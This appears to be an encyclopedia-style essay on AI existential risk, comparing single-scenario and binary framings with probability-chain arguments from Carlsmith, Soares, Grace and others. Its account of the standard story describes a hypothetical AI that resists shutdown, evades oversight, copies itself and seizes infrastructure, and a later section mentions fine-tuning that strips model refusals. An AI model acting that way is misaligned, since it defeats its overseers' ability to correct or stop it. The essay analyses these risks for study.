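# The scenario-agnostic approach to existential risk and the critique of binary views of AI catastrophe

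## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and what a scenario is

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers began to treat such events as a distinct category in the early 2000s, when attention was divided among nuclear war, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines and intelligent computers. Much of the attention now goes to artificial intelligence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly acknowledged some chance that AI will kill off humanity within the next decade.

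Much of the debate about AI catastrophe centers on one scenario, in which a superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task) escapes human control, and on two outcomes, doom or safety. Some critics object to the focus on one scenario, and others to the division into two outcomes. These objections are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires defining existential catastrophe and being clear about what scenarios are for.

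### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and called a risk "existential" if it is both global and terminal, meaning that an adverse outcome would annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A totalitarian empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could recover.

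Existential catastrophe included more than extinction from the start, and Bostrom divided it into four types. A "bang" is sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into a posthuman society, meaning one of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and greater abilities. This could happen if a world government froze technology. A "shriek" is a posthuman society that realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman society arises but gradually and irrevocably drifts until the things people value have vanished or nearly vanished. Bostrom listed risks under each type and included "something unforeseen" in all four lists, because he thought it foolish to be confident that anyone had already imagined every significant risk.

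In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks, so one technology could already lead to several outcomes, some of which left people alive. In the bang, a superintelligence has a badly chosen goal. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In one shriek, a flawed superintelligence might take over and run a posthuman world according to its faulty goals. In another, a small group might choose the goals of the first superintelligence and build a stable, repressive regime based on them.

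Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the definition nearly intact and redrew the classes around "technological maturity", the point where a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly get. Humanity can go extinct before that point, stagnate short of it, reach it in a dismally flawed way, or reach it in good order and suffer ruin afterwards. Most discussion, he complained, had looked at extinction alone. (The same paper sets out Maxipok, his rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, and for that purpose all four classes fall on the same side of one line.)

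Deciding whether a future is "dismally flawed" requires a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledged. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's founding assumptions, objects that abstract and ambiguous definitions hide moral and empirical commitments. It proposes studying catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of human existence, but this is hard to do without excluding cases that worry nearly everyone.

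The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) shows why in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Extinction is the most neutral definition available, but it has to be qualified as "premature", because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever anyone does. It also has to allow for successors, because humans might evolve into something else without any disaster. Even then, it leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Greaves prefers to keep the concept evaluative but study particular events, such as AI-enabled lock-in (entry into a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely to leave), in less loaded terms, which is part of what the critics ask for.

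Loss of "potential" covers the dictatorship, but only on some readings of the word. In one of Greaves' test cases a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, though there is a chance of around 1% that someone overthrows it. If potential means the value of the best future that remains possible, the takeover has destroyed nothing, since the best future is still possible. That seems plainly the wrong answer. She therefore turns to expected value, the average of what each possible future is worth, weighted by its probability. On a first version of this approach an event C is an existential catastrophe if

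E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]),

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction below 1. The left side is what C costs, and the bracket on the right is what extinction would cost. Put some made-up numbers in. Let the future be worth 100 in expectation before the takeover, 0 after extinction, and roughly 0 under the regime unless it falls, in which case the full 100 comes back. The takeover lowers expected value from 100 to about 1, a loss of 99, which passes any reasonable threshold.

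Greaves changes the formula in two ways. First, she prefers to measure how things would go if the event happened, holding fixed whatever the event does not cause. Suppose the regime is secretly permanent from its first day and the public finds out years later. Everyone's estimate of the future's value then collapses, so the original formula would also count the discovery as a catastrophe, although intuitively the takeover did the damage. Second, she requires the loss to be permanent, which excludes a brief episode of suffering so vast that it outweighs the rest of history.

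She leaves α open, writing that it might be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable. An event that destroys 60% of the future's expected value is therefore an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%, even if everyone agrees about what happened.

The definition matters for p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Published figures include 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such numbers gut feelings. It is unclear how much of that spread comes from disagreement about AI and how much from different definitions of doom. One person's estimate can also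 change with the definition. In *what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two figures that could each be called his p(doom), a 20% chance that most humans die and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

### The standard story of lost control

Most of the later arguments respond to roughly the following story. A company builds a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own. The goals are slightly wrong, either because the builders specified them badly or because training instilled different ones. The system helps to design a stronger successor, perhaps several times over, faster than people can study the results. Because more resources would help with almost any goal and a shutdown would prevent the system from achieving it, the system evades oversight, copies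 itself and resists being turned off. Eventually it controls enough infrastructure or weaponry that nobody can stop it, and humanity dies or loses its say over the future. The story does not require malice. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) compares it to the way humans have wiped out other species because it was convenient.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil review the tacit assumptions behind such futures and find that they center on the idea of a power-seeking intelligence that seizes control of critical infrastructure, or even of humanity as a whole. Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, existing systems cannot do this. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

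### Forecast, illustration, test

A scenario is a described course of events, and people write them for different reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research, offers the story above as a forecast. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its argument, calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not intervene, and MIRI's research leaders put the probability above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. Evidence that a step in the story is unlikely counts directly against such a forecast.

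Other scenarios are meant only as illustrations. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how disinformation, unemployment, new weapons and other harms from AI might worsen one another until they add up to catastrophe. He says this is plausible enough to deserve study, but does not present it as the most probable future. He also makes several assumptions without arguing for them, including that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for humans to follow. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a virus. He explains that he does not mean the scenario to convince anyone, but uses it as a concrete example for testing objections and replies.

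The third use is as a test case for plans. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), projects five scenarios from two variables: whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario splits into two endings. CFG started from 25 candidate parameters, and it likens its method to the climate pathways of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the energy scenarios of the oil company Shell. At most one of the ten endings can come true, but the set is still useful if it is varied enough to expose a policy that works only under one of them. Tests can also check how a plan holds up over time. A discussion of *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that holding the danger at a steady 1% a year still leaves about a 63% chance of catastrophe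 within a century.

Readers often mistake a description of how something could go wrong for a prediction that it will. Suppose a NASA engineer writes a memo on how a frozen valve could destroy a spacecraft, and a colleague replies that the mission will probably succeed. The colleague may well be right, but this doesn't refute the memo, because the engineer never predicted that the valve would freeze. To refute it, the colleague would have to show that the valve cannot freeze or that the spacecraft would survive if it did. Bales himself makes the comparison with NASA. Someone who dismisses his paper because the harms it describes will probably not combine into a catastrophe makes the same mistake. They would need to show that the combination is too improbable to be worth examining, which is much harder.

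### Two separate complaints

The first complaint is that concern about AI catastrophe, or policy against it, should not depend on a single pathway. A pathway is a causal route from present conditions to a catastrophe, and a scenario describes one instance of it. Nielsen makes the complaint most plainly when he says that whether a superintelligence gets out of control is "not fundamental" to whether it poses an existential risk. He does not deny that it might get out of control, but he worries that people who find rogue machines implausible will dismiss the whole danger. However, someone could accept that the concern is justified even if any one pathway proves implausible, and still think that useful policies have to target particular pathways.

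The second complaint is that AI has more than two possible outcomes, whereas the binary framing treats every future as either catastrophe or safety. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make a version of this complaint in *Beyond Existential Risk*, where they deny that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best achievable.

"Scenario-agnostic" describes an argument or policy that does not depend on one particular scenario coming true, so strictly it fits only the first complaint. It is a loose label with no founding text to define it, and the writers it might cover disagree with one another. Nielsen believes that many people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) at the leading companies have made extinction more likely. Bales wants people to keep worrying about AI takeover while also considering other dangers. MacAskill and Assadi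 argue that existential risk should not be the sole priority of people who care about the long-term future.

Either complaint can stand without the other. A pessimist might expect AI to bring engineered plagues, a nuclear war or a machine takeover, have no idea which, and be sure that each would kill everyone. She would accept the first complaint and reject the second. Someone else might worry only about machine takeover but think it could end anywhere from extinction to a comfortable life without political power. He relies on one pathway but rejects the binary. Christiano's estimates in *what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?* also allow for a range of outcomes after a takeover. He gives AI takeover a 22% probability and a takeover in which most humans die as a result 11%, so most people survive in half of his takeover scenarios.

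*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a set of estimates addressed to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lays out the two questions on separate axes. AGI is artificial general intelligence, the usual name for the stage before superintelligence. The estimates are judgement calls, and some totals are slightly off because of rounding.

| Outcome | Through loss of control | By other pathways | Total |
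| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrecoverable (existential) | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AGI-related catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The first complaint is about the columns, because on these figures preventing every loss of control would still leave about half of the existential risk. The second is about the rows, because the top one groups extinction with a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling, and no row covers a future that avoids catastrophe but still turns out far worse than it could have.

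## Can the danger be argued for without predicting how it happens?

Any detailed account of how AI might end humanity is probably wrong, because each detail could be mistaken. A forecast such as AI 2027, which follows a few companies and governments through several years of AI development, contains dozens of details. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story is only about 35% likely (0.9^10).

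Writers who refuse to rest their case on one pathway mostly accept this. They add that many different stories end in catastrophe, so the total probability can be high even if each story is unlikely. Twenty stories with a 3% chance each would give 60% if no two could happen together, and about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰) if they were independent. But if each story had a 0.1% chance, the total would be at most 2%, so the argument still needs some reason to think that the total is high.

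### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

One proposed reason is that survival requires many things to go right, so any one failure would be enough for catastrophe. Reasoning is conjunctive when an outcome requires all of several conditions, and disjunctive when any one of them is enough.

The best-known conjunctive estimate comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. He divides the danger into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. Nate Soares of MIRI gave his own off-the-cuff figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which responds to a 2021 version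 of the paper.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
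| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report.

Soares disagrees with the individual numbers, but he also distrusts the multi-step format. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to pick middling probabilities. If they put every step at around 50%, an argument with n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. His own figures show a milder version of the effect. He got 77% with a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% with six steps, though his views had not changed in between.

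The format can just as easily produce pessimism. Suppose an outcome requires five independent conditions, each with a 70% chance. The chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 17% if these are the conditions for catastrophe, but about 83% if they are the conditions for survival. Someone equally unsure about every condition can reach either conclusion, depending on which outcome they break into conditions.

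Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that many things must all go right for humanity to survive. He thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous, and puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse. He was responding to people who repeatedly told him that he seemed to be predicting one of a narrow set of outcomes. For humanity to survive, he thinks, there must be a way to use an early AGI to prevent anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers must also notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. Managers in the organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure, and nobody there can leak the technology.

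Neither survival nor catastrophe quite depends on every one of a series of conditions being met, though this is partly a factual question. Soares concedes that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination or a badly run team, so some of his conditions for survival could fail without causing ruin. Carlsmith's third premise could also be false without making anyone safe, because people might use well-behaved AI systems to build weapons. His figure covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, so it is a lower bound on the total risk from AI.

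Soares also leaves out a step that would lower his estimate. As a commenter called titotal pointed out, he assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks an AI that seeks power would face serious obstacles to getting it. An AI system that outperforms any individual worker might still lose to large organisations equipped with AI of their own. It would need to get computing power, money, and people or machines to do physical work, all without being noticed. Smaller failures might also lead to recalls, new laws or bans before a fatal one occurred. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered titotal that human intelligence is a low bar, since evolution never selected for scientific ability. He noted that AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after roughly 72 hours of playing against itself. The comparison supports his point only if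 taking over the world is sufficiently like winning at Go.

Carlsmith does not accept that the answer is to stop splitting claims into parts. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he gives the example of predicting that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely events, and he warns that treating such a claim as a single unit can hide this. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects to the claim Carlsmith chose to split. Carlsmith asks whether humanity gets to 2070 without a catastrophe, whereas Lifland would ask whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which is harder. He suspects that Carlsmith's framing pushes risk estimates down.

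### When conditions depend on one another

The figure of 17% assumed that the five conditions were independent. Suppose instead that all five depend on how competently humanity handles AI. There is an even chance that humanity handles it well, in which case each condition has a 95% chance, and an even chance that it handles it badly, in which case each has a 45% chance. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall. But the chance that all five hold is now

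½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.45⁵ ≈ 40%.

Meeting one condition is evidence of competence, which makes meeting the next more likely. The first has a 70% chance, and as each one is met, the chance of the next rises to 79%, 86%, 90% and then 93%. Multiplying these gives a 40% chance of meeting all five again. That chance would be 70% if the conditions always held or failed together, and it could be zero if they tended to exclude one another. So if we know only that each of the five conditions has a 70% chance, the chance of meeting them all could be anywhere between zero and 70%.

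Soares had used correlation to argue that Carlsmith's estimate was too low, but he accepts that it also makes survival likelier than his own list of problems suggests. He says that adding more problems cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, mainly because governments handled COVID-19 badly and then failed to prepare for the next pandemic. Carlsmith finds the example instructive but points to nuclear power, where comparatively small accidents produced a huge backlash. Even an overreaction to AI might help. The argument now depends much less on the number of conditions than on a judgement about institutions, and the two precedents support opposite judgements.

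A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog shows how hard it is to adjust for correlation even when trying to. Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger estimated the chances of five ways to avoid catastrophe, each assuming the earlier ones had failed: 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods do, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut it down, and 20% that it could not defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

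The blogger said that each number assumed the earlier protections had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that stating this assumption does not guarantee that the numbers reflect it. The two 70% figures suggest he is right to worry. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is probably hard, which should also make better methods less likely to work. Lowering only the second 70% to 40% doubles the final risk, to 5.2%. Harms also complains that the stages leave out gradual disempowerment and misuse, though the blogger had given misuse a separate 8%.

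The mistake can also exaggerate danger. A steady 1% risk each year compounds to 63% over a century, but Harms points out that a forecaster might pick 1% only because it felt modest, while knowing nothing in particular about a year such as 2093.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different reason for confidence, arguing that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. They compare a superintelligence to a strong chess engine. You cannot predict the engine's moves, or you would play as well as it does, but you can be nearly certain that it will beat you. On this view, being unable to describe how a superintelligence would kill everyone is weak evidence that it would not. Harms notes that they describe the claim in their title as an easy call but do not say the same about whether humanity will build superintelligence soon.

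MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) includes a description of the disagreement by Jack Rabuck, who had listened to a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky. The interviewer treated human extinction as the end of a long chain of events and kept asking Yudkowsky to predict each event. Yudkowsky thought that most paths led to extinction, so his argument gave him no way to predict which path events would take.

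The chess prediction works because we know a great deal about chess. The engine's programmers built it to win, and only one player can. Both sides start with the same pieces and obey the same rules. We can also calculate ratings from thousands of earlier games. Anyone making a similar prediction about AI has to argue for each of these conditions.

MIRI argues that AI's aims would conflict with humans' by imagining a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technical goal. MIRI claims that most such plans would kill everyone, because they would involve gathering resources and removing threats, and humans are both. Whether real AI systems will act on plans like that is disputed, and if they don't, there is no conflict for them to win.

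The assumption that both sides start equal is also doubtful. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) notes that intelligence is only one source of power, alongside money, allies, legal rights and the trust of others, and AI systems may begin with little of these. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. In chess terms, the engine might start without its queen, and a master can then beat a program that would easily win on equal terms. The usual argument assumes that greater intelligence eventually overcomes such disadvantages, and Grace says she knows of no reason to think so.

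We also can't infer from games how quickly a large advantage would appear. MIRI cites Go, where AI went from losing to professionals to being unbeatable in about a year. Grace cites chess, where programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level only in 1997. The room for improvement beyond human ability depends on the task. In a contest, being better than your opponent is valuable however good you both are, but even a superb forecaster may not be able to predict the weather much further ahead than humans can. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Vojtech Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson (2024) use chess to illustrate what makes a model informative. They say the formal model of chess is a good guide to the game but not to a war between two medieval kingdoms.

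The analogy shows that it can be reasonable to predict an outcome without predicting how it will happen. If an AI had aims opposed to ours and a large enough advantage in everything that mattered, we would not need to know its exact plan to predict the outcome. The analogy cannot show that such an AI is likely, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

Yudkowsky also argues that uncertainty is a reason for pessimism. If all arguments about the future are unreliable, he says, we should expect the solar system's matter to end up in a roughly random arrangement, and almost no such arrangement contains humans. Aryeh Englander, whose exchange with him appears in the same MIRI article, replied that we can also be uncertain whether this is the right way to picture the problem. Someone who gives 70% weight to a view on which doom is 95% likely, and 30% to views on which it is 10% likely,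 should put the overall chance of doom at about 70%. Yudkowsky answered that every hard problem attracts optimists who cannot see the difficulty, so their existence is weak evidence that the problem is easy. That is a good reason not to judge by the number of optimists, but it doesn't justify giving their arguments no weight. The article also says that having many routes to ruin doesn't settle whether ruin is likely, since NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right.

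### Asking for a survival story

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive AI, rather than how AI could destroy it. They start from the premises that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and they identify four main ways that could happen. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming powerful enough (a technical plateau), or humanity could ban the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

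All four ways humanity might survive face problems. A technical plateau looks doubtful given recent progress and investment in AI, and a ban would need the agreement of rivals who each gain by continuing. Alignment has to overcome competition for scarce resources and AI systems' possible resistance to human control. Oversight relies on fallible people and equipment, so small risks accumulate, and it would have to be almost perfect to work for the few thousand years the philosophers have in mind. They leave open whether destruction would come from weapons, a virus or gradual economic decline, and they count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as destruction.

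Cappelen and colleagues picture the four stories as layers of Swiss cheese. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so the probability of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures. They work through several sets of estimates. In the table, each layer's figure is its chance of saving humanity if the layers to its left have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
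| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival. It also gives a risk of 24% to 81% if each layer has a 5–25% chance of success, but the lower figure should be 32%.) Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are indefensible and that the risk is at least 5%. To get a risk below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of success, for instance, must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75%.

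Although the paper is about survival, its model resembles Carlsmith's in treating destruction as a chain of steps that must all occur, with each step being the failure of one layer of protection. The moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of destruction is the 1 in 2ⁿ that Soares warned about, with n equal to four. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of success would cut it to about 3%, and the paper allows for "other survival stories" of this kind. That seems fair, since an optimist should not have to say exactly how humanity would survive if a pessimist need not say how AI would destroy it.

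The layers can also interfere with one another. In one of their examples, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. Since successful oversight can make a ban less likely, the estimates have to be conditional, which makes them very hard to produce.

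Changing the question exposes assumptions that sceptics may not have examined. Someone who finds every story of destruction far-fetched may find a permanent worldwide ban just as far-fetched, but doubting both does not show which is more likely.

### An exhaustive list of routes

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman (2025) try to list every way AI could help to kill all or almost all humans. They sort these events into five categories according to who intended the killing: no one, a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. An event that fits several categories goes into the earliest.

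They write a story for each case. In the unintended case, robots come to dominate the economy and then politics, solar panels replace farmland because machines are the main customers, and people starve. In the story about states, automated drone fleets answer one border violation with another until the fighting spreads worldwide and destroys humanity. In another, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen. In the fourth, terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed every flaw in the plan. In the last, AI systems take control, keep the surviving humans content, and eventually harvest them for materials. The destruction counts as intended even if the actor meant to kill only some people, as long as almost everyone dies as a result.

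Critch and Tsimerman's list is exhaustive by construction, because killing is either intended or unintended, and any intention must belong to someone or something. They deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. The list also doesn't cover a permanent dictatorship that keeps people alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Critch and Tsimerman also give no probabilities, and their five categories do not imply any, even if the list is complete. Humanity has to avoid all five kinds of event to survive, which they admit is a tautology. If it has an independent 70% chance of avoiding each, its probability of survival is 17%, but if each chance is 99%, that probability rises to 95%. Their aim is more modest than estimating the risk. They want to give people in policy debates an answer when someone asks how AI could possibly kill everyone. Their stories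 can show that extinction could conceivably happen in several ways, but estimating its likelihood requires evidence about the individual steps.

### Branches that share a trunk

Having many routes to catastrophe strengthens the argument less if they all depend on the same assumption. Grace sets out the usual case for existential risk in three parts: advanced AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad, and the systems will be able to take control. The takeover could be fast or gradual, but both routes depend on the first two parts. If there is a 40% chance that AI systems pursue bad goals, and a 95% chance of takeover by some route if they do, the total is 38%. Further routes could raise it to at most 40%.

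Grace gives several reasons to doubt the shared assumptions. Companies may prefer AI systems that do useful work without pursuing a goal by every available means, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules. Systems that care only about the near future would have little reason to take over the world. An AI that learns human values from examples may get them only slightly wrong, just as image generators learn faces well enough that they almost always include a nose. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges mathematical results meant to support the idea that AI will seek power.

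One reply is to find routes to catastrophe that rest on different assumptions. A war between states or a terrorist attack does not require AI with bad goals, and Nielsen's case for concern drops the assumption that humans lose control. Including such routes makes the overall argument stronger. But they still assume that AI becomes powerful enough to make mass killing much easier, and Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau so that it would rule out both rogue AI and terrorist misuse. A good estimate would start with what the routes have in common and then add up the separate routes.

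Grace also tests the usual case by replacing "AI" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, their goals are not quite humanity's, and they have far more power than any individual. They cause serious problems, but few people think they are about to end the world. Defenders can reply that corporations consist of humans, are less intelligent than future AI or pursue their goals less consistently. Grace accepts that any of these might be the relevant difference, but says the argument must then include it as a premise, which people can dispute. She concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but she does not see how anyone could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

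### What could count against the claim?

A claim that AI is dangerous is hard to test if it leaves out how the harm would happen. Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. Nobody should test it directly unless they are already confident that it is false, and even indirect experiments may require building powerful AI, which would add to any danger.

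Mathematical models might be a safer way to investigate, but a model must include the features that the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stays still cannot settle that dispute. For AI, an informative model needs a world in which human wellbeing is complicated. Giving the AI two buttons marked "help" and "harm" would assume away the problem of specifying a goal. It must also be a world where almost everything can be changed or taken apart and humans can go extinct. The AI also needs some way round its restrictions, such as copying itself, manipulating other agents or using a feature of the world that its designers did not know about.

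Experts would also have to be able to solve the model, and each of these features makes that harder. The real world has all of these features, and nobody can calculate the best strategy in it. The researchers conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not the risk is real. The lack of a convincing formal model is therefore weak evidence of safety, and pessimists cannot expect such a model to prove them right.

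They suggest dividing the question into smaller problems that people can study separately, which gives a chain of premises like Carlsmith's an advantage. One of his premises predicts more than $1 trillion of damage from AI systems that seek power, which people would notice. He also thinks they might see increasingly severe failures first. Soares expects few such warnings, because he thinks an AI capable of that much damage would usually be capable of killing everyone. Years without a major incident would therefore do little to change his mind. Soares says his argument for ruin would be undermined if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else, and people can look for evidence of that without building anything dangerous.

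## Destructive power as the danger, whoever controls it

In his 2025 essay, Nielsen argues that superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it would confer, whether people or machines wield it. A few months earlier, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he observed that a completely obedient system could do great damage if it obeyed Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s. If he is right, proving that AI will never "go rogue" would rule out one danger without showing that humanity is safe.

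### Bostrom's urn

The argument rests on an idea from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

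Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he means by luck. Building one takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have any. He imagines a history in which anyone could have made one from common materials. In that history, governments try to ban nuclear physics, but the secret leaks, or scientists abroad rediscover it. Even in the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance.

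The Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. This means that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when national security is at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

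Those few matter a lot once a weapon is easy to get. If one person in ten million would use it, a world of 8 billion people contains 800 of them. Probably none of them can obtain the weapon if only one person in a million can, but all 800 can if it is available to everyone. Some black balls would be dangerous even if nobody wanted to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's examples include weapons that reward whoever strikes first, and profitable activities whose side effects add up to disaster.

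Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a loss of more than half of global GDP lasting over a decade. Humanity might recover from either. He mentions a separate version for existential catastrophe, and Nielsen's conclusion requires something close to it. Nielsen acknowledges that he uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. Some of his examples therefore support a weaker conclusion than his title suggests.

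Bostrom's remedy is also dangerous. Protecting the world against any easily made weapon of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of everyone, and protecting it against arms races would require much stronger global governance. A government with those powers might be very hard to remove if it turned tyrannical, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom says his arguments leave open whether such powers are desirable overall.

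### From useful knowledge to ruin

Nielsen starts by assuming that superintelligence exists and can act in the physical world. People will want it to discover as much as possible about nature, because many of its discoveries will be useful. But useful and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the danger.

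Superintelligence would speed all this up, perhaps uncovering technologies that would otherwise have taken centuries. It would also lower the barriers to using them. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, including some with scientific expertise, but its weapons had limited success. A similar group with access to superintelligence would have something like a team of brilliant scientific advisers.

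The AI might refuse to help, as commercial chatbots often do. Nielsen doubts that refusals can protect anyone for long, because armed forces and many open-source developers will want systems without such limits, and other people can remove them. He cites a study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking biological weapons. He also thinks unrestricted systems will be easier to build than restricted ones, because understanding reality is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

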